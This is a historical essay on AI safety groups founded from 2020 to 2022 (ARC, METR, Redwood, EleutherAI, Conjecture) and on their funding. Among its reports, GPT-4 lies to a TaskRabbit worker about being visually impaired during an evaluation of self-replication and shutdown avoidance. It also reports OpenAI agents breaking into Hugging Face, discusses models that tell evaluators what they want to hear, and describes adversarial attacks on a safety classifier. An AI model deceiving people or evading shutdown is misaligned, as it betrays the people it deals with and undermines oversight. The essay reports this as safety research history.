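ARC hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards understanding why the problem is hard. Nobody has found a complete solution, but *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) explains part of the difficulty. It proves that feedback based only on an AI's behaviour can never guarantee an honest AI, even if all the feedback is correct. In its example, an AI answers questions about the weather from a report of temperature, rainfall and wind. Developers can check its answers about those measurements, but the report leaves out sunshine, so they cannot directly reward correct answers about it. An AI that gives its real opinion about the sunshine and one that gives the answer its evaluators would accept can therefore both have a perfect record in training.

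This confirms the breaker's suspicion for a large class of methods. The theorem shows that such training can't guarantee an honest AI, though it might still produce one most of the time. The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that examine the model's internal calculations as well as its answers.

Other researchers still use ARC's two reporters to think about language models. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites experiments in which signals inside a model predicted whether a statement was true even when the model's text was misleading. This supports ARC's assumption that models can have knowledge that their text doesn't reveal. The paper proposes telling a model during training how well informed each evaluator is, then asking it in use for the answer that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. The model would have to extend the pattern to an evaluator better than any in its training,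 and ELK is about whether it would do so honestly.

### A very small organization

ARC needed far less money than Anthropic because theoretical research requires little computing. Christiano hoped to hire about two researchers in 2021 and then double the staff every year or two. By early 2022, ARC had two researchers, Christiano and Mark Xu. According to *ARC is hiring!*, they wanted to add one or two more, at salaries of $150,000 to $400,000. Christiano also sat on the board of Redwood Research.

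Open Philanthropy gave ARC $265,000 in March 2022, roughly enough to pay one researcher for a year. ARC was almost a year old by then, so the grant cannot explain why Christiano founded it. EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center* lists just over $260,000 in total from Open Philanthropy as of July 2022, so this was probably its only grant to ARC up to that point. FTX's charitable foundation gave ARC $1.25 million. After FTX went bankrupt, ARC said it would return the money.

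### From ARC Evals to METR

In 2022 ARC hired Beth Barnes, another former OpenAI researcher, to start a team that would test the most advanced AI models independently of the companies that built them. The team became known as ARC Evals, and Christiano continued to work on theory. His 2021 announcement had not mentioned such tests, although he had talked about advising laboratories on when to deploy a model.

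The team became widely known for its work on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The team tested whether the model could copy itself, acquire money and computers, and avoid being shut down, and found that it could not yet do so effectively. In one test, GPT-4 needed to solve a captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs, and got help from a worker on the website TaskRabbit. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to be a person with poor eyesight. Because the researchers carried out some of the steps for it, the test was much stronger evidence that the model could deceive someone than that it could act alone.

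Christiano told TIME that his good relations with people at OpenAI and Anthropic had made these tests easier to arrange. He had former colleagues at both companies after the 2020 split. In September 2023, ARC announced that the team would become a separate organization, and in December the team took the name METR, for Model Evaluation and Threat Research.

In 2026 METR is much better known than ARC. It measures the length of the tasks AI agents can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person. It also investigated the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI of the danger from AI agents inside those companies.

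METR also works inside one of those companies. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment and desks. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, as Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require them to remove some sensitive information.

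The first result came on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. Anthropic's models are probably improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. METR took no payment for the work.

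Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could state its main conclusions freely and list what was missing, but readers have to trust its judgment on much of the rest. Gyges (2026) had already argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Those ties helped the team get access to models, but they make it harder for METR to be the non-partisan outsider Christiano had in mind.

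ARC itself still works on theory. Christiano is its executive director and, according to MATS's *Paul Christiano*, also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The online profile *Alignment Research Center* describes ARC's recent research as an attempt to explain mechanically why neural networks behave as they do. Such explanations could help in the vault example. The camera normally shows a diamond because one is there. If it showed one for a different reason under a new plan, developers could notice the difference without having to trust the model's answer.

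## How did Redwood Research begin, and what did it try first?

Redwood Research was the last of the three groups to start work in 2021. Like ARC, it was a small nonprofit with Paul Christiano on its board, but it ran experiments on trained models instead of working on theory. Nate Thomas, who had a doctorate in physics, was chief executive. Buck Shlegeris, formerly of MIRI, was in charge of technology, and Bill Zito handled operations. The board's three members were Thomas, Christiano and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy.

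*The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* gives the fullest account of Redwood's origins. In it, Shlegeris talks with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who joined at the end of 2021. Shlegeris says that he and several others dropped a different project in mid-2021 to do empirical research on AI safety. He does not name the project or explain why they dropped it. Redwood's leaders also did not name it when they answered questions online in October 2021.

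They did not give GPT-3 as a reason for the change. In October 2021, someone asked how readers could be sure that staff were writing the answers and not a language model, and Redwood jokingly posted GPT-3's reply. GPT-3 also came up in the work history of Daniel Ziegler, a Redwood researcher who had worked on it at OpenAI.

GPT-3 could still have influenced Redwood even if no one named it. Redwood's leaders said they focused on prosaic alignment, and guessed that researchers had done less than half of the alignment work possible with existing models. They thought there might be ten or more untried projects as useful as the 2017 paper on RLHF. A new laboratory therefore had plenty to do with the models of 2021, of which GPT-3 was the best known. This better explains why Redwood's plan was feasible than why its founders changed direction that summer.

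### The end of MIRI's main research program

Shlegeris had another reason to look for new work. Since 2017, MIRI had put most of its effort into searching for an alternative to gradient descent. In December 2020, its director, Nate Soares, wrote in *2020 updates and strategy* that this project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He could not tell whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory behind it was wrong.

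Part of the trouble was that the project was slow. Soares thought alignment research would be of little use if it arrived after AGI, so a project that might eventually succeed could still be worth abandoning if it was moving too slowly. GPT-3 might have made AGI seem closer, but Soares did not mention it, and MIRI had already been disappointed with the project's concrete results in December 2019, before GPT-3 or the scaling laws came out.

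MIRI had enough money. It spent slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020 and received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy. It skipped its usual winter fundraiser because it did not yet have a new plan to show donors. Some staff left for other work, while others tried to rescue the old research or began new experiments. MIRI's leaders were still pessimistic about most other people's approaches too, and did not expect its next project to closely resemble them.

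Shlegeris recalls that MIRI had "kind of given up" on the main thing he had been working on there. There were few obvious alternatives. Some graduate students worried about AI taking over, but their supervisors mostly did not, or had not thought carefully about the arguments. MIRI announced the failure about half a year before he switched, so it may have led him to Redwood, though he doesn't say so. The failure would have given him a reason to move even without GPT-3, but it doesn't explain why he chose experiments on language models, since he could have left MIRI and gone on doing theory.

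Redwood's leaders had their own argument for experiments. They expected an AI company to adopt a safety method if the pressure to use it, whether from employees, customers or regulators, outweighed the inconvenience. Redwood wanted to reduce the inconvenience. One of its examples was a method that worked only in Haskell, the programming language MIRI liked. A company with all its tools in Python would be very reluctant to rewrite them, even though Haskell might be just as good in principle. If Redwood had already tried a method on a small scale and fixed its practical problems, companies would have less reason to refuse it.

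### Teaching a model to avoid injuries

Christiano suggested the first experiment, which began in early August 2021 according to an online profile, *Redwood Research*. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) describe the result in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. They wanted a system that would never make a particular kind of mistake, whereas the usual goal in machine learning is to do well on average. An AI system that controls something important could perform very well on average and still cause a disaster through a single mistake.

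They needed a harmless stand-in for a disaster, and chose physical injuries in fan fiction, stories that amateurs write about characters from existing books and films. The system had to read three sentences of a story and write a fourth in which nobody came to any new harm. It worked like this:

1. A language model called the generator writes the fourth sentence. Redwood used GPT-Neo, an open-source imitation of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters, and trained it further on fan fiction.
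2. Paid contractors read thousands of these snippets and label each one as injurious or not. If they are unsure, Redwood counts it as an injury.
3. A second, smaller model, the classifier, learns from the labels to estimate the probability that a snippet contains an injury.
4. People then attack the classifier by looking for snippets that do contain an injury but get a probability below 5 percent.
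5. Redwood adds these failures to the training data, trains a new classifier and has people attack again. This is called adversarial training.
6. When the system is in use, the generator keeps producing sentences until the classifier accepts one.

Redwood originally planned to also train the generator against the classifier, much as developers train a model against a reward model in RLHF. It decided this was unimportant because filtering gave nearly the same result.

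Attacks are necessary because rare failures hardly ever turn up by chance. Redwood estimated that finding one by labeling random snippets would cost about $10,000. A contractor deliberately looking for one with the right software could find it for about $8.

The software highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's output. When a contractor clicked on a word, the software offered plausible replacements, starting with the one that would lower the estimated probability of injury the most. A contractor could begin with an obvious injury and change one word at a time until the classifier missed it.

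| Classifier | Source of the new training examples | New examples | Injuries missed, out of 2,447 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | None | 2 |
| After round 1 | Contractors working unaided | 1,492 | 3 |
| After round 2 | GPT-3, paraphrasing the examples from round 1 | 12,514 | 2 |
| After round 3 | Contractors using the software | 4,904 | 2 |

The last column comes from a test on about 100,000 ordinary snippets, of which 2,447 contained an injury. All four classifiers caught about 99.9 percent of the injuries, including the baseline, which had no adversarial training. This was mostly because Redwood set a very strict cutoff. The classifiers rejected any snippet with more than about a 0.2 percent chance of containing an injury, and so also rejected roughly a quarter of the harmless ones. This did little damage to the stories. Raters preferred filtered sentences to unfiltered ones about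 49 percent of the time, where 50 percent would have meant no difference in quality.

The test could not show whether adversarial training helped with ordinary text, because there were almost no failures left to remove. Two misses and three misses are effectively the same result. The training did make attacks slower:

| Average time to find a failure | Baseline classifier | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
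| With the software | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Without it | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

The 44-minute figure could be anywhere from 31 to 67 minutes. The final classifier also blocked most of the attacks that had worked on earlier versions. Its remaining failures seemed milder to the one researcher who compared them, rating ten snippets for each classifier without knowing which was which. The worst example for the baseline was a conversation about a character's injured hand, which ended with someone exclaiming that it was the character's only one. The worst for the final classifier was a scene in the afterlife in which a woman sees her father, and the reader has to infer that he is dead.

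Doubling the attack time would be useful for a spam filter, but Redwood wanted a system that never failed. A contractor with no special training could still break this one in less than half an hour. Some readers had hoped the time would increase by a factor of thousands.

### The correction

Redwood's first public account of the experiment, in 2022, overstated its success. Several people objected, and Shlegeris says Karnofsky's criticism was the most helpful. Redwood added a note to the original post saying its tone had been too positive, and published a much gloomier assessment in September.

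By then Redwood had more evidence of failure. Thomas had spent about 40 minutes with the attack software and found a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The final classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10 percent and let the sentence through. Redwood also checked how well the classifier had learned from the contractors' attacks. At an ordinary cutoff of 50 percent, the classifier labeled more than 99 percent of a new set of such attacks as safe, although most of them contained injuries. It had caught any such attacks only because the real cutoff was so strict.

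Redwood suspected that even the longer attack times partly overstated the classifier's improvement. The classifier might have learned to recognize the odd wording that the software tended to produce, without getting better at recognizing injuries. It also got little practice with blatant injuries, because Redwood had asked the contractors to push the estimated probability of injury as low as possible, which led them to write borderline cases.

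The choice of task was a deeper problem. The classifier usually failed because it didn't understand the story, and a larger model would have understood more. Under Christiano's definition, such failures are a separate problem from alignment. Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* makes a similar distinction in its account of the experiment. These failures should disappear as models improve, since a model capable enough to be dangerous could also recognize an injury. It is less clear how many examples a capable model would need to classify injuries exactly as people do, and Redwood's small classifier could provide little evidence about that.

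Outside critics said Redwood should have expected the failure. Researchers had spent almost a decade trying to make image classifiers resist attack, with poor results even when attackers could change an image only slightly, whereas Redwood let its attackers write anything. One of its academic advisers replied that any ambitious project looks foolish once it has failed. He thought the problem was worth attempting, but that Redwood took too long to notice that its methods were not working. This seems the fairer criticism, since the aim was valuable and a failure after two months would have wasted little effort.

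Shlegeris now says the project went "kind of surprisingly badly". He thinks Redwood should have assumed that its first machine learning paper would be poor and picked something it could finish in a month. There was so little safety research at the time that even very small projects could have contributed something. The paper appeared at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, but few people built on it. Anthropic later used a similar idea when it trained classifiers to stop its models from helping with dangerous requests. Shlegeris asked one of Anthropic's researchers whether Redwood's work had been useful, and the researcher said it had made little difference.

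### Money, staff and competition for hires

Redwood had ten staff in October 2021. At first, when it had about six, they all worked on the injury experiment. The project team grew for some months and then shrank to four, who finished the paper. Redwood hired mostly from the effective altruism movement, and few of its researchers had much machine learning experience.

Redwood was well funded for its size. Open Philanthropy recommended four grants to it totaling $9.42 million, which was more than MIRI spent in all of 2020 and about 35 times what Open Philanthropy gave ARC. Redwood needed more than ARC because it had to pay for engineers, contractors and computing. Open Philanthropy began supporting Redwood in 2021, before Redwood had published any research, so the funder was relying mainly on its opinion of the people involved. It knew them well, since Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy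 while sitting on Redwood's board. Critics later described this as a conflict of interest.

Jaan Tallinn gave Redwood another $1.274 million in the first half of 2022, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) reported. The FTX Future Fund promised $6.6 million more, which Redwood never received. Open Philanthropy later added $10.7 million over 18 months. Some of this grant went to Constellation, a large shared office in Berkeley that Redwood ran for several safety organizations.

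Good researchers were harder to find than money. When Redwood's leaders were asked in October 2021 what would hold it back over the next five years, they first mentioned hiring people who could lead machine learning projects and also think clearly about alignment. Anthropic wanted the same people. Shlegeris says he hoped to make Redwood the obvious place for a safety researcher to work, and felt he had to make it look strong and competent. He thought Anthropic was misleading recruits about its work, and he regrets trying to compete on those terms instead of being more careful about accuracy. This is a rival's opinion of Anthropic, but his admission about Redwood helps explain the tone of the first write-up.

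### The bootcamp

Redwood also tried to increase the supply of researchers. In December 2021 it brought about 40 people to Berkeley for the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp, three weeks of intensive training. Shlegeris got the idea from a programming course he had taken at 19, where the students slept on the office floor. Many of them were older than he was and needed it to rescue their careers. One, a former wedding photographer from Minnesota, was afraid he couldn't support his family. Shlegeris remembered how hard everyone worked, and how much faster people learned when someone nearby could help them with annoying technical problems.

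Shlegeris estimates that about 70 percent of the bootcamp's purpose was to improve the skills of people who already wanted to work on AI safety, and the rest was to interest new people. Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, attended and found it useful. Another participant, a young trader at a well-known financial firm, said at the start that he was unlikely to give up his salary for safety work, but he later joined an AI company to do it.

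Shlegeris thinks perhaps most of the participants now work on AI safety, but he acknowledges many would have done so anyway. Without a comparison group, nobody can say how many careers the bootcamp changed. Redwood also gained Greenblatt, who came to write teaching materials and stayed.

### Interpretability and causal scrubbing

In late 2021 Redwood's leaders still thought the injury experiment had gone well. They split the staff between further adversarial training and interpretability, partly because Anthropic had shown them its unpublished research on transformer circuits. Shlegeris also thought interpretability would suit him because he was good at inventing mathematical concepts. He now considers this a poor reason, because that skill turned out to matter much less than a willingness to run simple experiments.

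Redwood's best-known result was about sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The smallest version of GPT-2 correctly continues with "Mary", and the researchers traced this to 26 of its attention heads. Shlegeris had encouraged them to find the biggest circuit they could. He thinks the work was useful partly because it showed that such explanations are often less tidy than researchers would like.

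Redwood also developed causal scrubbing, a method for testing explanations. Suppose a researcher believes that one part of a model records only the previous token. That part should then do the same thing in any two texts with the same previous token. The researcher can take the part's output from one such text, insert it while the model processes the other, and check whether the model's predictions get worse. If they do, the part must be doing something that the explanation leaves out. The researcher can make all the substitutions that an explanation allows to get a score for how much of the model's performance it accounts for.

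Redwood's staff tried this on various explanations that researchers had proposed over the years, and the scores were disappointing. Shlegeris says they had believed some of these explanations were good, and that the results shook them.

Greenblatt reached a similar conclusion in mostly unpublished research. He studied how very small language models, with two to four layers, predict whether "is" or "was" comes next. He chose this because it affects a model's loss a lot, whereas other researchers tended to choose behavior that looked easy to explain. After reading a huge number of examples, he found a large number of small rules, many of which adjusted or partly canceled others. He could describe some of them but could not give a simple account of the whole. He concluded that researchers who find one real mechanism can easily mistake it for the full explanation, when it may account for only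 a small part of what the model does. His evidence comes from tiny models, though he doubts that larger ones are much easier to understand.

In December 2022 Redwood was running another bootcamp, this time on interpretability. During a week's break, Shlegeris became steadily more doubtful that the research made sense. For most of the practical uses he and Greenblatt could think of, there seemed to be an easier method that did not require understanding the model in detail. They now think Redwood should probably not have worked on interpretability at all, although Greenblatt worries that Redwood has since become too cautious about ambitious projects. From 2023 Redwood moved towards AI control, which means finding ways to use powerful AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm.

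## Which other safety groups started between 2020 and 2022, and why?

The people who started Anthropic, ARC and Redwood mostly came from existing AI safety work. The most direct path from GPT-3 to a new safety group outside OpenAI was through EleutherAI, which hobbyists started. In July 2020 a few volunteers set out to build a copy of GPT-3 that anyone could download, and less than two years later some of them founded Conjecture, a safety company in London.

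### How EleutherAI began

Connor Leahy, one of the founders, told the story in the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 3*. Stuck at home during the pandemic, he was spending time on a machine learning server on Discord, a chat service. After reading a paper about training very large models, he suggested it would be fun to build one like GPT-3. Someone replied, "This, but unironically." Leahy still had free use of many of Google's AI chips from an earlier attempt to copy GPT-2, so he, Leo Gao and Sid Black started their own server.

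EleutherAI (2021) recalled in an anniversary post that nearly everyone in machine learning was unimpressed by GPT-3 at the time, and that the founders did not expect to get very far. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, describe the early members as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. Anyone could join the group's server, read almost all of the discussion and start helping.

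The group clearly formed because of GPT-3, but it is harder to say how much safety had to do with it. The anniversary post calls safety research "a primary motivation" from the beginning, and Phang and colleagues also date the group's interest in alignment to its start. Leahy says the project began as a joke and became a hobby, which the members later began to take seriously. Both accounts could be true if the founders already worried about AI and chose the project because it sounded fun. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 033*, Leahy said the scaling laws interested him more than anything else about GPT-3. He wanted to know whether the laws would hold up, how hard such models were to build, and how the models worked inside.

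### Copying GPT-3 without OpenAI's budget

OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training text, so the volunteers collected 800 gigabytes of their own, with a higher share of scientific and technical writing than usual. They called it the Pile and released it on 1 January 2021. The next day they announced that CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, would lend them chips for free. In return, EleutherAI would thank CoreWeave prominently, publish the finished model and try to make a smaller version that was cheaper to run. VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open-source OpenAI's GPT-3* reported that OpenAI had by then licensed GPT-3 exclusively to Microsoft. Stella Biderman, one of EleutherAI's leaders, told members that CoreWeave liked the idea of breaking Microsoft's monopoly.

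EleutherAI released its first GPT-Neo models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, in March 2021. Its volunteers had stored them for months because they thought nobody would care about models that small. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, followed in June and did about as well as the version of GPT-3 closest to it in size. GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, came out in February 2022 after a global chip shortage delayed it. It was the largest language model the public could then download, but only about a ninth the size of GPT-3.

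The volunteers had planned to stop training GPT-NeoX after one pass through the Pile, or about 300 billion tokens. But the loss was still falling, so they continued to 400 billion. They had accidentally matched Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter about two months before DeepMind published its results.

### Was releasing the models good for safety?

EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* argues for releasing a model similar to GPT-3 because some safety research requires access to the model itself. OpenAI's customers could send GPT-3 a prompt and read the answer, but they could not examine its parameters, which interpretability researchers need to do. It says small models were not a substitute, because some abilities, such as few-shot learning, were too weak in them to study. It also argues that a model similar to GPT-3 was probably safe enough to release, because GPT-3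 had been in use for a while without causing a catastrophe. EleutherAI said it would not release a model with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do.

The second argument is that OpenAI did more than 99 percent of the damage when it published the GPT-3 paper, which showed that building such a model was possible and fairly simple. Any government or large company could now pay to build its own. The third is that restricting language models would do little to reduce disinformation, which people can already spread with paid commenters and social media.

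The second argument was correct for rich organizations, since Huawei and the South Korean company Naver both announced models with around 200 billion parameters in spring 2021. It is weaker for everyone else, because a small-time spammer can't train a large model but can download one. The Long-Term Future Fund was also unconvinced and, by one grantmaker's account, turned down an application from Leahy because EleutherAI seemed to be mostly making AI more capable, though the fund was interested in paying for alignment research.

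The first argument has held up best. Redwood used GPT-Neo to write the stories in its injury experiment, and David Bau's group at Northeastern University used GPT-J to study where a model stores facts and how to change them. Neither project depended on a model as large as GPT-3.

EleutherAI also drew people into safety work. Shivanshu Purohit, an engineer who joined in its first year, wrote that it had made him focus on AI safety for the first time. Leahy said in 2022 that five core members had changed jobs as a direct result of EleutherAI, four of them to work on alignment. Gao later did alignment research at OpenAI. The numbers are small and come from people who were proud of the project, but most groups have weaker evidence that they changed people's careers.

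### From EleutherAI to Conjecture

The volunteer model worked less well as the pandemic eased. People with jobs and social lives did not want to spend their evenings fixing bugs, and EleutherAI later compared managing them to herding cats. Leahy had already thought of starting a company when Nat Friedman, then the head of GitHub, gave the group money in the autumn of 2021 and asked him whether he had ever considered it.

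Conjecture announced its launch on 8 April 2022. Its founders were Leahy, Black and Gabriel Alfour, and most of the early staff came from EleutherAI, a community that formed to copy GPT-3. According to a biography of Alfour from the podcast Clearer Thinking, using GPT-3 made him increasingly worried that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. He studied the subject, joined EleutherAI and met Leahy there. For Alfour, at least, GPT-3 seems to be why he changed careers.

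In its announcement, Conjecture said it expected AI to advance quickly, generally accepted the scaling hypothesis and thought the first AGI would probably use modern machine learning methods. It therefore planned to work on prosaic alignment. Leahy said that no other organization was acting as if AGI might be five years away, and that even a 30 percent chance of this justified doing so.

Readers questioned the plan that weekend in *AMA Conjecture, A New Alignment Startup* (adamShimi, 2022). Ethan Perez, an AI researcher, asked why the founders had not joined an existing group, and why they needed products when safety donors had so much money. Leahy replied that they wanted to pursue their own research ideas, which a new employee can rarely do. They had also wanted at least $10 million quickly. He said safety donors seldom gave that much to an unproven team and attached more conditions than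 venture capitalists did. The FTX Future Fund did not yet exist when they were raising money, though Sam Bankman-Fried became one of their investors.

GPT-3 also influenced Conjecture's business plan. Leahy thought existing language models made possible a huge number of useful products that hardly anyone had built yet. Conjecture could sell some of these to pay for its research without having to build more powerful models than its competitors.

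Another reader pointed out that Conjecture described itself on its website as "an artificial general intelligence company", and asked how it would avoid making the AI race worse. Leahy said the wording was "overzealous" and would change. He admitted that he had no reliable way to prove Conjecture was not racing, beyond saying so and acting accordingly.

Conjecture also gave up EleutherAI's habit of working in public. It kept research private until an internal review approved its release, because work meant to make a model easier to understand might accidentally reveal a way to make it much more powerful. Its first projects were mostly in interpretability. One studied polysemanticity, in which a single unit in a neural network responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to say simply what the unit represents. Conjecture also ran Refine, a program to help new researchers develop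 their own approaches to alignment, but it seems to have fallen short of its aims. Leahy ran the company until 2026, according to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, and now works for ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against developing superintelligence.

EleutherAI nearly fell apart after many of its leaders left. Biderman reorganized it, and in early 2023 it became a non-profit research institute. Other groups were releasing large models by then, so EleutherAI could spend more time studying them.

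### Other new groups

Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, and Oliver Zhang founded the Center for AI Safety in 2022. They wanted more machine learning researchers to work on the dangers of AI, and one of their first projects was a summer course for students. The center's *AI Safety Research* page includes a research plan that Hendrycks and three colleagues published in September 2021. They wrote that recent large models had created new safety problems. The plan divides the field into making systems withstand unusual conditions and attacks, detecting hazards, steering what systems do, and reducing the risks of using them.

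FAR AI also began in 2022, as the Fund for Alignment Research. Its founders, including Adam Gleave, a doctoral student at CHAI, thought academics with good safety ideas often lacked engineers to carry them out, so they hired engineers to help. An early project offered prizes for tasks on which language models get worse as they grow. In another, researchers trained a program that beat one of the strongest Go programs with odd moves an amateur could have countered.

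Jaime Sevilla and several colleagues founded Epoch AI the same year to study trends in AI and forecast where they might lead. They had already collected data on more than a hundred machine learning systems, including GPT-3, and found that the compute used in training had doubled about every six months since 2010.

The training program MATS started at the end of 2021 with support from a student initiative at Stanford. It paired new researchers with an experienced mentor. The first mentor was Evan Hubinger, who had compared 11 safety proposals the week GPT-3 came out. The program's original name, ML Alignment Theory Scholars, suggests that the organizers intended it more for theory than for experiments on large models.

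### Existing groups that changed course

Ought ran experiments on splitting hard questions into small ones. Before GPT-3, no model could answer the small questions well enough, so people had to answer them. In 2020 Ought was also developing Elicit, a tool for recording forecasts. GPT-3 gave Ought a practical way to pursue the goal it already had. Once Ought had access to the model, it turned Elicit into a research assistant that finds scientific papers and uses GPT-3 to summarize what each says about the user's question. Ought's reason was that people can check a system's work more easily if they can see each step as well as the final answer.

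At OpenAI, the departures around the end of 2020 left the alignment team short-staffed. Jan Leike came from DeepMind in January 2021 to lead it. In September the team published a method for summarizing whole books with a version of GPT-3. The model summarized short passages, then summarized groups of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary was left. People could judge each step without reading the book. Christiano had proposed this kind of approach years earlier, but GPT-2 could barely have done it.

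The table compares what these groups said about language models at the time. It leaves out MATS, which mainly trained people for research elsewhere.

| Group | Year it began or changed course | Did a source from the time mention GPT-3, language models or scaling? |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | 2020 | Yes, copying GPT-3 was its first aim |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Yes, as part of its founders' earlier research |
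| ARC | 2021 | Yes, but only in answer to a reader's question |
| Redwood Research | 2021 | Yes, but only in passing |
| Center for AI Safety | 2022 | Yes, as a source of new safety problems |
| FAR AI | 2022 | Yes, as a subject of research |
| Epoch AI | 2022 | Yes, as part of a longer trend in compute |
| Conjecture | 2022 | Yes, as a reason for its choice of research |
| Ought | 2021 | Yes, it built its product on GPT-3 |
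| OpenAI's alignment team | 2021 | Yes, it trained versions of GPT-3 |

A group's mention of language models is weak evidence that they influenced its founding, because by 2022 almost any new machine learning group would have mentioned them. Of the groups covered here, only EleutherAI said it was founded because of GPT-3.

### How many groups began each year?

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists 69 technical safety groups with their founding years. Of these, 26 started between 2020 and 2022, compared with 11 from 2010 to 2019 and 30 from 2023 to September 2025. The other two, MIRI and FHI, date from before 2010.

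| Year | Groups founded |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 5 |
| 2017 | 1 |
| 2018 | 2 |
| 2019 | 0 |
| 2020 | 3 |
| 2021 | 9 |
| 2022 | 14 |
| 2023 | 10 |
| 2024 | 15 |
| 2025, to September | 5 |

The average number of new entries rose from about one a year in the 2010s to almost nine in 2020–2022. ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022, so it can't explain most of this increase. The entries vary greatly in size. Ten of the 26 from 2020–2022 are at universities, mostly a single professor's research group, and one is a researcher working alone. That leaves 15, compared with five for the whole of the 2010s.

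McAleese found the groups by searching the web with an AI tool in 2025, then visited their websites. This method easily misses groups that have closed, and the list marks only three closures, all in 2024. Older groups have had more time to disappear, so the list probably undercounts those founded in the 2010s. The *Timeline of AI safety* records that Ought and Median Group both launched in 2018, but neither is on McAleese's list. Adding them would double the count for that year. One commenter noticed that many Chinese groups were missing too.

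Some of the dates are also debatable. McAleese lists Redwood under 2021 and METR under 2023, though both seem to have begun in some form earlier. But errors like these could not explain the whole increase. For the 2010s to match the rate of 2020–2022, McAleese would have to have missed about 75 groups from that decade. The field was small then, and at one point its largest technical safety team had seven research fellows.

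## How much did philanthropic budgets grow, and where did the money come from?

Apart from Anthropic and Conjecture, the safety groups founded between 2020 and 2022 had little to sell, so most depended on donors. Philanthropists gave more to AI safety in 2022 than in 2019, but the size of the increase depends on how grants are counted. If each grant is counted in full when awarded, Open Philanthropy's AI grants grew by roughly a quarter between those two years. If policy grants are excluded, they grew roughly fourfold.

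### The starting point

The usual estimate is that donors in the effective altruism movement gave about $40 million to reducing risks from AI in 2019, or 10 percent of the $416 million they gave to all causes. It comes from *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. For 2020, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated in *The Precipice* that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing risks from AI.

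The $40 million is an average. 80,000 Hours divided Open Philanthropy's grants for 2017 to 2019 by three and made small adjustments. It then guessed that other donors interested in the long-term future or in the movement itself gave $30 million a year, and split that amount between causes based on its impressions. It warned readers to treat all the figures as extremely rough.

Two grants probably account for most of the average. Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017 and $55 million in January 2019 to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Together these come to about $28 million a year over three years, which leaves about $12 million a year for everyone else, including MIRI and CHAI. A few million dollars more could therefore make a large difference to technical research.

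### Funding by year

The table lists the main funding sources for AI safety, including policy work. A blank cell means there is no separate figure for that year.

| Source | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | At least $58M | At least $4M | At least $59M | $72M | At least $193M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | | | | | About $23M |
| Long-Term Future Fund | | | | | Up to $6M |
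| FTX Future Fund | 0 | 0 | 0 | About $32M | About $32M |
| Two cryptocurrency gifts to MIRI | 0 | 0 | About $20M | 0 | About $20M |
| Cryptocurrency gift to the Future of Life Institute | 0 | 0 | $665M | 0 | $665M |

Open Philanthropy's figure for 2022 is the sum of nearly 50 published grants in its category "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". The figures for earlier years include only a few large grants, to CSET, MIRI and CHAI, so the true totals were higher. In 2019, for example, Open Philanthropy also supported Ought and a class of doctoral students. The 2020 figure is very low mostly because no grant that year was as large as CSET's.

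The rows overlap because Open Philanthropy provided about 40 percent of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022. The fund was small in dollars but important to people entering the field. Its median AI safety grant was $25,000, compared with $100,000 for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about ten times as much for Open Philanthropy.

These donation figures exclude what AI companies spent on their own safety teams. By 2023 the teams at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture probably cost about $32 million a year, though the figure could be from $19 million to $54 million.

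### Five years of money in one month

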